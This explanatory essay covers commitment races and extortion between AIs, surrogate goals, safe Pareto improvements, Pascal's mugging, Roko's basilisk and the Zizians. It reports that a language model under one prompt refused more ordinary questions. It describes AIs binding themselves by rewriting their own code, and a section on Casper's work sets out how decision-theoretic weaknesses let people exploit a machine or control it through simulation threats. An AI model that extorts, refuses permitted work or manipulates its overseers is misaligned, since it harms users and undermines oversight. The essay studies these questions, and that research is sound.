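Suppose Alice must decide whether to throw away her steering wheel before she can see Bob's car, and that if both drivers keep their wheels, both will swerve. Let q be the probability that Bob has already thrown his wheel away. Alice's expected value is −9q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 14q if she throws hers away and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q if she keeps it, so she should throw it away if q is below 1/6. If each driver thinks the probability that the other has already done so is 0.1, each expects 3.6 from throwing the wheel away and 2.8 from keeping it, so both throw their wheels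 away and crash.

If Alice can predict Bob well, working out that he will dare has the same effect on her as seeing him do it, so it doesn't matter which of them commits earlier in time. This gives her a reason to commit before she thinks hard about him, and he has the same reason if he can predict her. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to commit early to be worst between agents who deal with each other only by prediction, since they can't bluff and might learn something they would rather not know each time they think further.

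Even commitments meant for self-defence can lead to disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have adopted different standard formulas for a fair bargain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they must divide 100 acres and the second AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is 66⅔ acres for the first and 33⅓ for the second. If each AI has committed to fight for its share under the formula that favours it, the first will demand 66⅔ acres and the second 50, and they will go to war because there are only 100 acres to divide.

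People rarely destroy each other this way, but Kokotajlo argues that this doesn't guarantee AIs will be as sensible, because an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, whereas people seldom manage to make a lifelong commitment on a whim. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately she couldn't make herself do it.

### Would rational agents race?

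Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet somebody who seems committed. He would treat such a commitment like an unfair offer in the ultimatum game, giving in just rarely enough to make the demand unprofitable. In the game of chicken, Alice could answer a committed Bob by daring with a probability just over 1/7. Bob would then average slightly less than the 3 he would get if both swerved, so committing first would gain him nothing. If he commits anyway, Alice averages about −0.43 instead of the 1 she would get by swerving.

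Kokotajlo agrees that agents who reason like this will probably avoid disaster. He worries about agents who look only at the future consequences of each act. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to anyone who has credibly committed. He fears that people might build such an AI, since the existing accounts of rationality that experts would use, including CDT, EDT and standard game theory, mostly judge acts this way. An AI might also reason this way while it is still immature, and commit itself before it learns better.

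Wei Dai doubts that the problem has a good solution even in theory. He has worked on it on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He finds it just as plausible that clever agents would all try to win the race, or would mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky conceded a structural difficulty that he can't resolve, and said he had been describing what a solution would have to look like.

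Kokotajlo has suggested giving an AI a near-absolute rule against letting others exploit it, together with a habit of not thinking about particular adversaries until it understands bargaining better. Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the other side may reason the same way. An agent who expects to lose bargaining power by compromising might adopt its own rigid rule of demanding a large share. It would then punish a target who refused, even though it gained nothing by doing so, because the commitment looked worthwhile when it was made. Kokotajlo accepts that a rule against exploitation can't protect you from an agent who will hurt you at a loss to itself.

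They also differ about how well AIs will do in practice. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is that AIs squabble, agree on some rules and set up a stable government, as people have done. Dai thinks people are rather bad at resisting threats, and worries that AIs trained on human judgement will share this weakness, or do worse when they meet threats unlike any in human history. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has observed bargaining between agents who can rewrite themselves.

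### Updateless agents with different priors

Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows whichever policy looked best before it learned anything, which might seem to prevent these races. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when the payment can no longer benefit it.

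Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this doesn't solve the problem, because the best policy depends on the prior. An updateless driver who thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob has committed will commit to daring. One who thinks the chance is 30% will wait, because committing then has an expected payoff of 0.8 and waiting 2.4. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a prior on which the other is likely to back down. Each commits to daring, the best policy by their own prior, and they crash. An agent willing to revise its policy on meeting the other would avoid the crash, but others could exploit that willingness.

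Soto points out a problem with letting an agent learn everything and then decide which information to act on, which would otherwise help. If the agent's rule for deciding depends on what it has learned, others can exploit that dependence. Otherwise, the prior has already determined the choice. He thinks agents may find kinds of information that are usually safe to learn, though he sees no rule that works for every prior.

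Yudkowsky answered that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn freely and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this description but worries that the earlier self must still decide which facts its later conduct should depend on, and that agents with different priors will decide differently.

Greater intelligence may not help either. As a Go program improves, it beats people more easily but not copies of itself, because the copies improve too. Soto thinks coordination is like playing against a copy, since smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at grabbing a larger share. He considers it unlikely (under 50%) that most superintelligences will coordinate easily from the start. This is a judgement about agents nobody has built, but his argument shows that we can't conclude they will get along just because they will be updateless.

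### Norms among distant agents

Andrew Critch argues that if many civilisations reason about each other without contact, each can save effort by asking what nearly all of them would accept. He calls the resulting shared norms acausal normalcy, and describes them as less strange than individual deals between distant agents. He compares the process to moral philosophy, in which people already try to work out what anyone who reflected on the question would endorse.

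Critch expects widely shared norms to be simple and to concern respect for boundaries. Respecting a boundary, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border, means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. "Ask before you enter my home" seems a better candidate for a universal norm than "copy this season's fashions". An agent that extorts a distant civilisation, or fills its surroundings with copies of itself without consent, would break such a norm.

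The norm could discourage extortion even if the victim is weak, because other civilisations could refuse to deal with the offender. Suppose an AI would gain 100 units by frightening somebody into helping it, and its dealings with everyone else are worth a million units. If extortion gave it a one-in-1,000 chance of losing those dealings, its expected loss would be 1,000 units, ten times the gain.

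This assumes that many such civilisations exist, that they reach roughly the same norms, and that enough of them are willing and able to respond to violations they can only infer. It also assumes that they are hostile to extortion in particular, and Critch leaves the detailed argument for boundaries to another occasion. Soto's argument is a reason to doubt that they would reach similar norms, because agents with different priors may form different ideas of what everyone would accept.

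One commenter on Critch's proposal asked how differences in power would affect it. An agent that knows it is the strongest has little need of the others' approval, although an agent can rarely be sure of this. The same commenter wondered whether norms that suit powerful beings might include helping such beings come into existence, and if so, which ones. Such a norm would come close to Roko's demand. If Critch is right, one-to-one extortion looks like a poor strategy in a crowded universe, but the prevailing norms may still be unkind. He also doesn't think they would make AI safe, because people often break norms and an AI might never discover these.

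### Burning 100 dollars

If some threats will be made whatever anyone does, it would help to make them less harmful when they are carried out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named the idea "surrogate goals" in 2017. His *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a surrogate goal as a "meaningless" extra goal that an agent adopts so that threateners will target it instead of something that matters.

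*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Bob leaves his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. To protect himself, Bob could have instructed the agent beforehand to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on attacks. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and expect the same response. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

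Suppose the agent gives in to such threats 40% of the time, and Bob would lose $500 by leaving the market and $2,000 from the advertisements. The original threat costs him 0.4 × $500 + 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,400 on average. The threat to burn money costs him only 0.4 × $500 = $200. Alice does equally well either way, since she has the same chance of driving him out and loses the same $100 if she fails. She therefore has no reason to resist the arrangement, which is an advantage over a policy of never giving in. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong her bargaining position is.

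The arrangement works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about the burned money as much as about the attacks. If she suspects that it has only been told to say so, she will go back to threatening to run advertisements. To judge this, she needs considerable insight into how the agent makes decisions, which she might get by inspecting a program but could hardly get by talking to a person.

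Even if the surrogate goal is fully credible, Alice is indifferent between the two threats and might still choose the harmful one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his business than to threats to burn money. But if Alice has never heard of the surrogate goal, she will threaten the business anyway, and she is more likely to carry out the threat because the agent is less willing to give in.

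*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) examines the further difficulty that the threatener knows things the target doesn't. Suppose the advertisements would bring Alice $30 in new business, so carrying out that threat costs her only $70. She would then rather threaten to run the advertisements than threaten to burn $100. Bob could offset the difference if he knew about the $30, but if he guesses too high, burning money becomes a more profitable threat than the one Alice had before, which invites more threats. The surrogate goal could also attract people who would never have threatened Bob otherwise, because a smear campaign might damage Alice's reputation, while burning her own banknotes might upset nobody. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also lists private information among the main obstacles.

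### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) calls such an improvement safe if it leaves everyone at least as well off however the original game would have gone. Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement.

Alice and Bob might avoid a crash by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Each would get 3 on average, but if both expect to get 5 by daring, neither will agree to the toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's paper on applicability avoids this disagreement by changing the payoffs without changing anyone's reasons for acting. In its example, Bob has a third option, to concede, which yields 8 for Alice and 0 for him. He would never choose it in the original game, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces a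 total of 8, compared with at most 6 from the other outcomes, and they can share the surplus if they can make binding agreements about payments.

They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. The papers determine what they really do and who pays whom, with these results:

| | Bob writes "dare" | Bob writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice writes "dare"** | −2 each | Alice 5, Bob 3 |
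| **Alice writes "swerve"** | Alice 3, Bob 5 | 4 each |

For instance, if Alice writes "dare" and Bob writes "swerve", Bob concedes and Alice gives him 3 out of her payoff of 8. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the relative size of all the gains and losses, so a player who maximises expected utility should write down whatever she would have done on the road. Whatever the two players choose, neither ends up worse off than on the road, and usually at least one does better. The −2 when both dare has to stay bad, because if they replaced the crash with 3 each and left the other original payoffs alone, both would always dare, and anyone who had expected to win 5 would reject the plan.

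The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other player does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible for calculating machines but less so for people, who may be readier to write "dare" on paper than to drive at an oncoming car.

The paper also describes a way for Alice and Bob to do better in the original game, which has no option to concede. They agree that if both write "dare", they will actually both swerve and pay an outsider the 24 units that a crash would have destroyed. Each is still left with −9. An outsider who thinks each of them will dare with probability 1/6 expects to receive 24 × 1/36, or 2/3, and should be willing to pay up to that much for the contract. Alice and Bob split the price and keep it whatever happens.

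Written promises may also be easier to trust than an agent's altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider two countries disputing a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each could claim it by announcement or by sending its navy. They could instead settle the dispute on paper and commit to act on the result. Anyone can check afterwards whether a country kept its word, so courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce the promise without anyone inspecting how the country makes decisions.

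*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes renegotiation for programs that can read each other. Each program computes the outcome of playing its usual strategy against the other's. If that outcome would be a wasteful conflict and both programs have a suitable renegotiation clause, they switch to one that is better for both. DiGiovanni, who worked on this proposal, suggests installing such safeguards early and leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs.

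These methods still leave some bargaining, because there may be many possible improvements and each side will prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made improvements much more common, but also tended to make it harder to agree on which one to choose. Less is at stake in that disagreement than before, provided that failing to agree only returns the players to the original game.

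### Experiments with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

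The aim was to make a language model as likely to give in to the burning of money as it had been to the ordinary threat. The researchers tried four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further on examples, so that it gave its usual responses to ordinary threats when someone threatened to burn money.
- **A three-step procedure** asked the model whether a text contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.
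- **The same procedure with a trained translator** used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers added instructions to correct two default behaviours that would have made the tests uninformative. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made every method look successful, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The results therefore don't show how the models would respond to threats without such instructions.

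They sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in. Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt was far behind. The ranking was the same for each model they tested. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so one result is based on usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should affect only responses to threats. Bob doesn't want his agent to campaign against an artist who burns banknotes in protest. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when it did not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt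 also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, much worse on some standard tests of ability, mostly because Claude refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on those tests. The researchers favour the three-step procedure overall because it intervenes only when it detects a threat to burn money.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and also tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. These models were already old when the results appeared, and they are several generations behind the models of late 2026. Newer models might follow the simple prompt better, or be more likely to refuse to give in because burned money does their user no harm. The experiments also measure only how the target responds, not whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money.

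These tests involve ordinary threats, in which a known threatener states a demand, rather than threats from hypothetical future agents. A person worried about Roko's basilisk could hardly make herself care about burned banknotes as much as about torture, or prove to an AI that doesn't yet exist that she had done so. Surrogate goals are better suited to the threats between advanced AIs that worry Dai. An AI acting for people could have such a goal from the start, and another AI able to inspect it could then threaten that goal instead of the people's welfare.

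## How the reasoning is used to exploit people and machines

A surrogate goal protects people from a threatener who could hurt them. Pascal's mugger almost certainly can't hurt anybody, but he may still get his five dollars if his target multiplies the size of the harm he threatens by a credence that she will not set to zero. Anyone who knows she reasons this way can exploit her.

### Naming a bigger number

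Suppose again that a target gives a stranger's threat a credence of 10⁻¹⁴ however many victims he names. She will then give up five dollars once he names more than 140 billion. To get her savings of $10,000, which could save nearly three lives elsewhere, he has to name about 286 trillion, but he needs no extra evidence. In general, if she considers giving in as bad as the loss of c lives and her credence is p, any number above c/p will persuade her. The same method would also get her to sign a contract or lie in court.

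Wikipedia's article *Pascal's Mugging* points out that somebody who accepts this logic can lose everything to repeated demands. If she has $10,000 and a mugger takes five dollars a visit, her savings last for 2,000 visits. She learns nothing from paying, because the supposed victims live outside our universe and she sees the same thing whether he has spared them or invented them, so the likelihood ratio is 1. His coming back is perhaps a little suspicious, so each visit might halve her credence in his threat. Her credence would then fall by a factor of about 10⁶⁰² after 2,000 visits, and he could more than offset that by naming 3^^4 victims.

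Other people will hear that she pays. She arrived at her credence of 10⁻¹⁴ by assuming that only one ordinary stranger in a million would try this bluff. If one in ten now tries it, her credence drops to 10⁻¹⁹. A mugger then has to name 14 quadrillion victims instead of 140 billion, which is just as easy.

She might refuse in order to keep her money for a later stranger with better evidence. Expected utility counts the lives she expects to save by waiting, but today's stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh them. If two strangers make opposite demands and she finds them equally credible, she obeys the one who names more victims, and switches if the other then names a larger number.

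*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an essay on LessWrong, raises the familiar objection that expected values are averages over many deals. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁴, the target would have to pay about 100 trillion strangers to meet one genuine threatener. That would cost $500 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. The essay concludes that some probabilities are too low to care about. This view has the problems already described for probability thresholds. Limiting the target's utility would also help, since a mugger would then have to raise her credence, which takes evidence or at least a more convincing story.

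### Weak points in capable machines

A machine without this fault may have others. Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a superintelligent system could make obviously bad choices when somebody sets out to exploit it. He calls a weakness an Achilles heel if people can introduce it through design or training, it lasts, it causes failures in rare situations, and it hardly affects performance otherwise. Ordinary testing would probably miss such a weakness. For instance, evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same act in most situations, so a machine following either could do well for years before it faced a case designed to defeat it.

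In one example, based on work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, an accurate predictor takes money from a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) without lying to her. He lets her take one of two boxes, having put a debt of $1 in the box he expects her to take and $3 in the other. Let q be her credence that the debt is in the left box. Taking the left box is worth 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q dollars, and taking the right box is worth 4q − 1. These add up to 2 for any q, so at least one box looks worth $1 or more to her. She plays and loses $1. The sum stays the same however often she has lost, so she plays again. Someone who treats her own choice as linked to the prediction would decline, because she expects to find the debt in whichever box she takes.

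Agents who put no limit on how much they can gain or how long they can wait can also be exploited. For example, an account might double every day for a $1 fee and pay out only when its owner closes it. If the account holds $10, waiting a day adds $10 for $1, and waiting another day adds $20 for $1. An owner who always decides by this comparison, and never expects to run out of days, never closes the account. Whoever collects the fee receives $1 a day indefinitely and never has to pay anything out.

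Casper also considers using a threat from a hypothetical agent to control a machine. A machine would have a reason to behave well if it believed that it was probably in a simulation and that the simulators would switch it off for behaving badly. In an invented example, a machine is 90% confident that it is in a simulation. Behaving well is worth 1 to it in either case. Misbehaving is worth nothing in a simulation and G in the real world, so the machine misbehaves only if 0.1 × G is greater than 1, that is, if G is above 10. If its utility can never exceed 5, it behaves. If it values every extra paperclip as much as the last and could make billions of them by misbehaving, it misbehaves. Bounded utility therefore protects a machine against wild claims but makes it easier to control with a threat that it finds probable.

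This control might not last. A machine that never saw the simulators intervene could gradually stop believing in them, and one that learned why people had taught it the belief could drop it at once. Casper also has doubts about other uses of these weaknesses, because real systems may not follow any single decision theory, and a system that understands its own flaw can build a successor without it. A powerful machine might also ignore the rules of a game and take the money. His cases are theoretical, but the language models that gave in to pointless threats in the surrogate-goal experiments showed a cruder weakness in practice.

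### A pint to save humanity

People who would laugh at a claim to magic powers may take a more ordinary story seriously. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a descendant of Pascal meets a stranger in a pub. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity, and that only a brewery that develops vaccines on the side can make a vaccine in time. The brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the stranger says the descendant can save everyone by buying the stranger a pint.

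Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. Supposing that it is real, he gives the rest of the story one in a million. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, about ten quadrillion lives are still to come. The expected number of lives saved by the pint is

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10

Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance something else will destroy humanity anyway, which cuts the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. The stranger converts this to 200 days, but at his own figure of 20,000 days per life it should be 2,000. Either is a good return on £2, and Pascal buys the beer.

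The number of future lives comes from published estimates, so the stranger can't keep raising it. His advantage is that Pascal has to invent credences on the spot for events far outside his experience. At $3,500 per life saved, £2 spent elsewhere would save about 1/1,300 of a life. Even after the 99% correction, Pascal's credence would have to be 130 times lower to justify refusing. Hardly anyone can distinguish a story with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true from one that is a thousand times less likely.

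The stranger then warns Pascal that his decisions will depend on such stories for the rest of his life, even with no mugger present. On the way to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make some future leader slightly more aggressive, and he hopes the two risks cancel. The stranger replies that the risks need not be exactly equal, and that any difference decides where Pascal must shop. This is the problem of cluelessness again, in a form that somebody could exploit. The owner of the first shop would only have to tell Pascal about the orange packaging and not mention the diplomat. Whoever chose which possibilities Pascal heard about could then control what he did, without lying to him or threatening him.

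### Appeals to enormous stakes

A fundraiser can claim that $100 for his institute has at least a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving humanity and its ten quadrillion future lives, which works out to an expected ten lives or more. The donor can't prove that the chance is smaller. But a rival institute could make the same claim, and so could someone who wants to close both institutes. If the argument works just as well for a different request, it is persuasive only because the stake is so large. A politician makes the same kind of argument if he defends a law by saying that no sacrifice is too great to prevent extinction, but doesn't explain how the law would reduce the risk.

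The stake can also be one person's supposed potential. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan's article in the magazine *Asterisk*, draws on interviews with ten people close to small groups on the edges of the rationalist community, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better. The leader of one group convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. By that reasoning, his recovery was worth any amount of their time, money and care. Brennan also spoke to a man who used to get out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned to program and became less depressed, so belief in enormous stakes does not always harm the believer.

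Large stakes alone do not make an appeal a mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* criticizes the use of the term regardless of the probability, and argues that the case for work on AI safety is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. Suppose, for illustration, that your vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and that the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. Your vote then has an expected value of $30,000 to the country. The chance is small, but past elections help us estimate it, and every vote changes the count.

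Critics can reply that nobody has counts like these for donations that prevent catastrophes. Even with a good forecast of extinction by AI, a donor would not know how much her $100 will change the risk. One way to judge her donation is to imagine many people making the same one. If a million donors could together cut a 1% risk by a tenth, each would reduce it by one in a billion on average. That effect is tiny, but it is a share of something that could plausibly happen, whereas buying the man in the pub a million pints would achieve no more than buying him one.

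People can also use the label "Pascal's mugging" to dismiss real dangers. According to the Forum's entry, an extinction risk of 1 in 100 per century is the same as 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Someone who wants the public to ignore a hazard can quote the per-minute figure and call any concern about it a Pascal's mugging.

### The ban and the publicity

Roko's basilisk frightened people although nobody was trying to profit from their fear. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had terrible nightmares about the possibility of such punishments. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article on thought experiments of this kind as implicit religion, dates Yudkowsky's angry reply to 24 July 2010 in its references. Yudkowsky then deleted Roko's post and its comments, and banned the subject from the site for several years.

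According to LessWrong's account, the ban had the opposite of its intended effect. A few months later, an anonymous editor wrote about the affair on RationalWiki, taking the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument. Other editors misread Roko's post as support for Yudkowsky's plans for AI. Users couldn't correct these mistakes on LessWrong while the ban lasted, so RationalWiki remained the main source for years. Readers also couldn't find the standard objections on LessWrong, where people had made them.

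In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". *The Conversation* later explained it to readers who had heard that it had brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together.

The ban was weak evidence that the moderator believed the threat was real. Suppose he would delete such a post with probability 0.9 if he believed this, and 0.6 if he thought only that the post would upset people and help nobody. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5. LessWrong's account cites advice from a study of information hazards that it is often best to carry on as if no hazard existed. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single odd incident. Nobody knows how many people would have read the post if he had left it up.

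### When reassurance feeds the fear

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that about once a month, a new user comes to LessWrong frightened of Roko's basilisk or something like it. Others used to explain why there was nothing to fear, but the newcomer would then ask about a variation they hadn't covered. Raemon, the moderator who wrote the guide, came to think no explanation would be enough. Many of these people seemed to be in a loop, returning to the question because they were anxious and becoming more anxious each time. The monthly figure covers only people who post on LessWrong, so it doesn't show how common the fear is.

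The mugging helps explain why reassurance fails. An answer lowers the reader's credence but not to zero, and she imagines a punishment so terrible that even a small remaining chance seems to matter. She can always think of another variation, just as the mugger can always think of a larger number. One commenter had been thinking about the subject for roughly ten months, had spent the previous few days reading about it, and felt stuck. The commenter mainly feared having already thought about such agents in too much detail. Yudkowsky had shouted about this danger in 2010, so his warning may have given anxious readers another worry.

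Raemon suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the thoughts persist, a therapist or psychiatrist. Another suggestion is to ask a friend to take the worry seriously for one or two conversations, so as to understand it well enough to move on. A commenter adds that a therapist can treat the anxiety without understanding acausal trade. There is little evidence for any of this. Raemon had never seen anybody go from very worried to calm, and asked readers who had done so to describe what worked.

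Another commenter objected that moving on means not taking the idea seriously, and that people who are worried may resent this if nobody has answered their argument. He still thought moving on was often right, because there are many important questions that a given person can't make progress on.

### A group linked to violence

Journalists have connected these ideas with the Zizians, a violent group that broke away from the rationalist community. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* (2026) links the group to six deaths since 2022, including those of two of its own members. *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us* (Byron, 2025), published in *The Nation*, describes the Zizians as people who thought that they alone could save the world from Roko's basilisk. Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes a blog post by Ziz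 LaSota, whom the authorities call the group's apparent leader. LaSota had come to expect that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's AI would have punished her for *not* trying, so even people who take such threats seriously disagree about what the threatener wants.

Neither belief explains why anyone would attack a landlord or a border agent. Brennan blames an obscure decision theory under which you should always escalate when threatened, but calls any account of the group speculative because there are no former members to ask. Such a theory would distort the case for refusing threats, because escalation causes harm of its own, and landlords and police officers can't read anyone's decision procedure. By the earlier test, a landlord who tells a tenant to pay or leave isn't even making a threat if he would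 rather have the property empty than occupied by someone who doesn't pay.

The criminal cases were unresolved in early 2026, so the charges were still allegations. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* counted seven defendants in three states. One had pleaded not guilty to murder over the Vermont shootout in which the agent died. Whittle (2026) reported in February that one member of the group had left a Maryland jail on bail. Even if the defendants shared a belief in the basilisk, that would not show that the belief motivated any particular act.

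### Defences and the warnings they block

A defence against bad appeals will also stop some good ones. Suppose you receive 1,000 alarming appeals over your life, of which 10 are sound, and acting on each one costs $1,000. A rule that rejects 99% of the unsound appeals and half of the sound ones would save you about $985,000 but make you ignore five real dangers. The rule is worth having if ignoring a real danger costs less than about $197,000 on average. That average has to come from how past warnings turned out, because if each new appeal supplies its own figure, a mugger will name one above $197,000.

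A rule against acting on arguments you can't check would have saved Pascal his money. But few people can check the science behind a tsunami warning or a vaccine, so the rule is too strict unless it lets you rely on independent people who have checked. Even then, following it would mean ignoring warnings about new dangers that nobody has had time to examine. Brennan credits rationalists with correct views on COVID-19 while many others were still saying that masks didn't work. The same willingness to ignore experts also led some of them to trust a charismatic leader, whose claims they were no better able to check.

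It also helps to ask who gains if you believe a claim. Someone who profits from a warning might give it whether or not it is true, so their word has a likelihood ratio closer to 1. That is a reason to discount their word, but not any separate evidence they have. A charity fighting a real epidemic also needs donations, and a manufacturer may gain if you believe its product is safe. The question doesn't help with the basilisk, because people pass it on out of fear or curiosity and gain nothing from your belief.

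You can also set rules before anyone pressures you. Someone who never gives more than $100 a year to long shots can lose only $100 a year to muggers, and someone who always waits a week before paying has time to think. In a real emergency, the cap will prevent her from responding fully, and the wait may make her too late to help. An exception for high enough stakes would make either rule useless, because the mugger will always claim that it applies. Perhaps the most valuable rule is never to hurt anyone because of an argument about enormous stakes. That rule would be wrong in some imaginable cases, but a person persuaded that she is in one is more often mistaken than right.

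People who don't share your assumptions can catch errors in your reasoning that you can't see. Brennan thinks that isolation probably made the Zizians' beliefs seem more plausible to them, and found that groups stayed healthier when their work had results in the outside world. But outsiders may also laugh at a correct warning because it is unfamiliar. Raemon thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and concedes that the arguments for this probably bewilder newcomers as much as the basilisk does. A friend who dismissed both ideas for sounding strange would be right about the basilisk but, if Raemon is correct, badly wrong about AI.

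People who fear the basilisk are also reluctant to ask for help, because they think describing it will put their friends in danger. A few secrets, such as the design of a weapon, do call for such caution. Someone who isn't sure whether her idea is dangerous to share can tell one sensible person in private, which gives her a second opinion at far less risk than publishing it.
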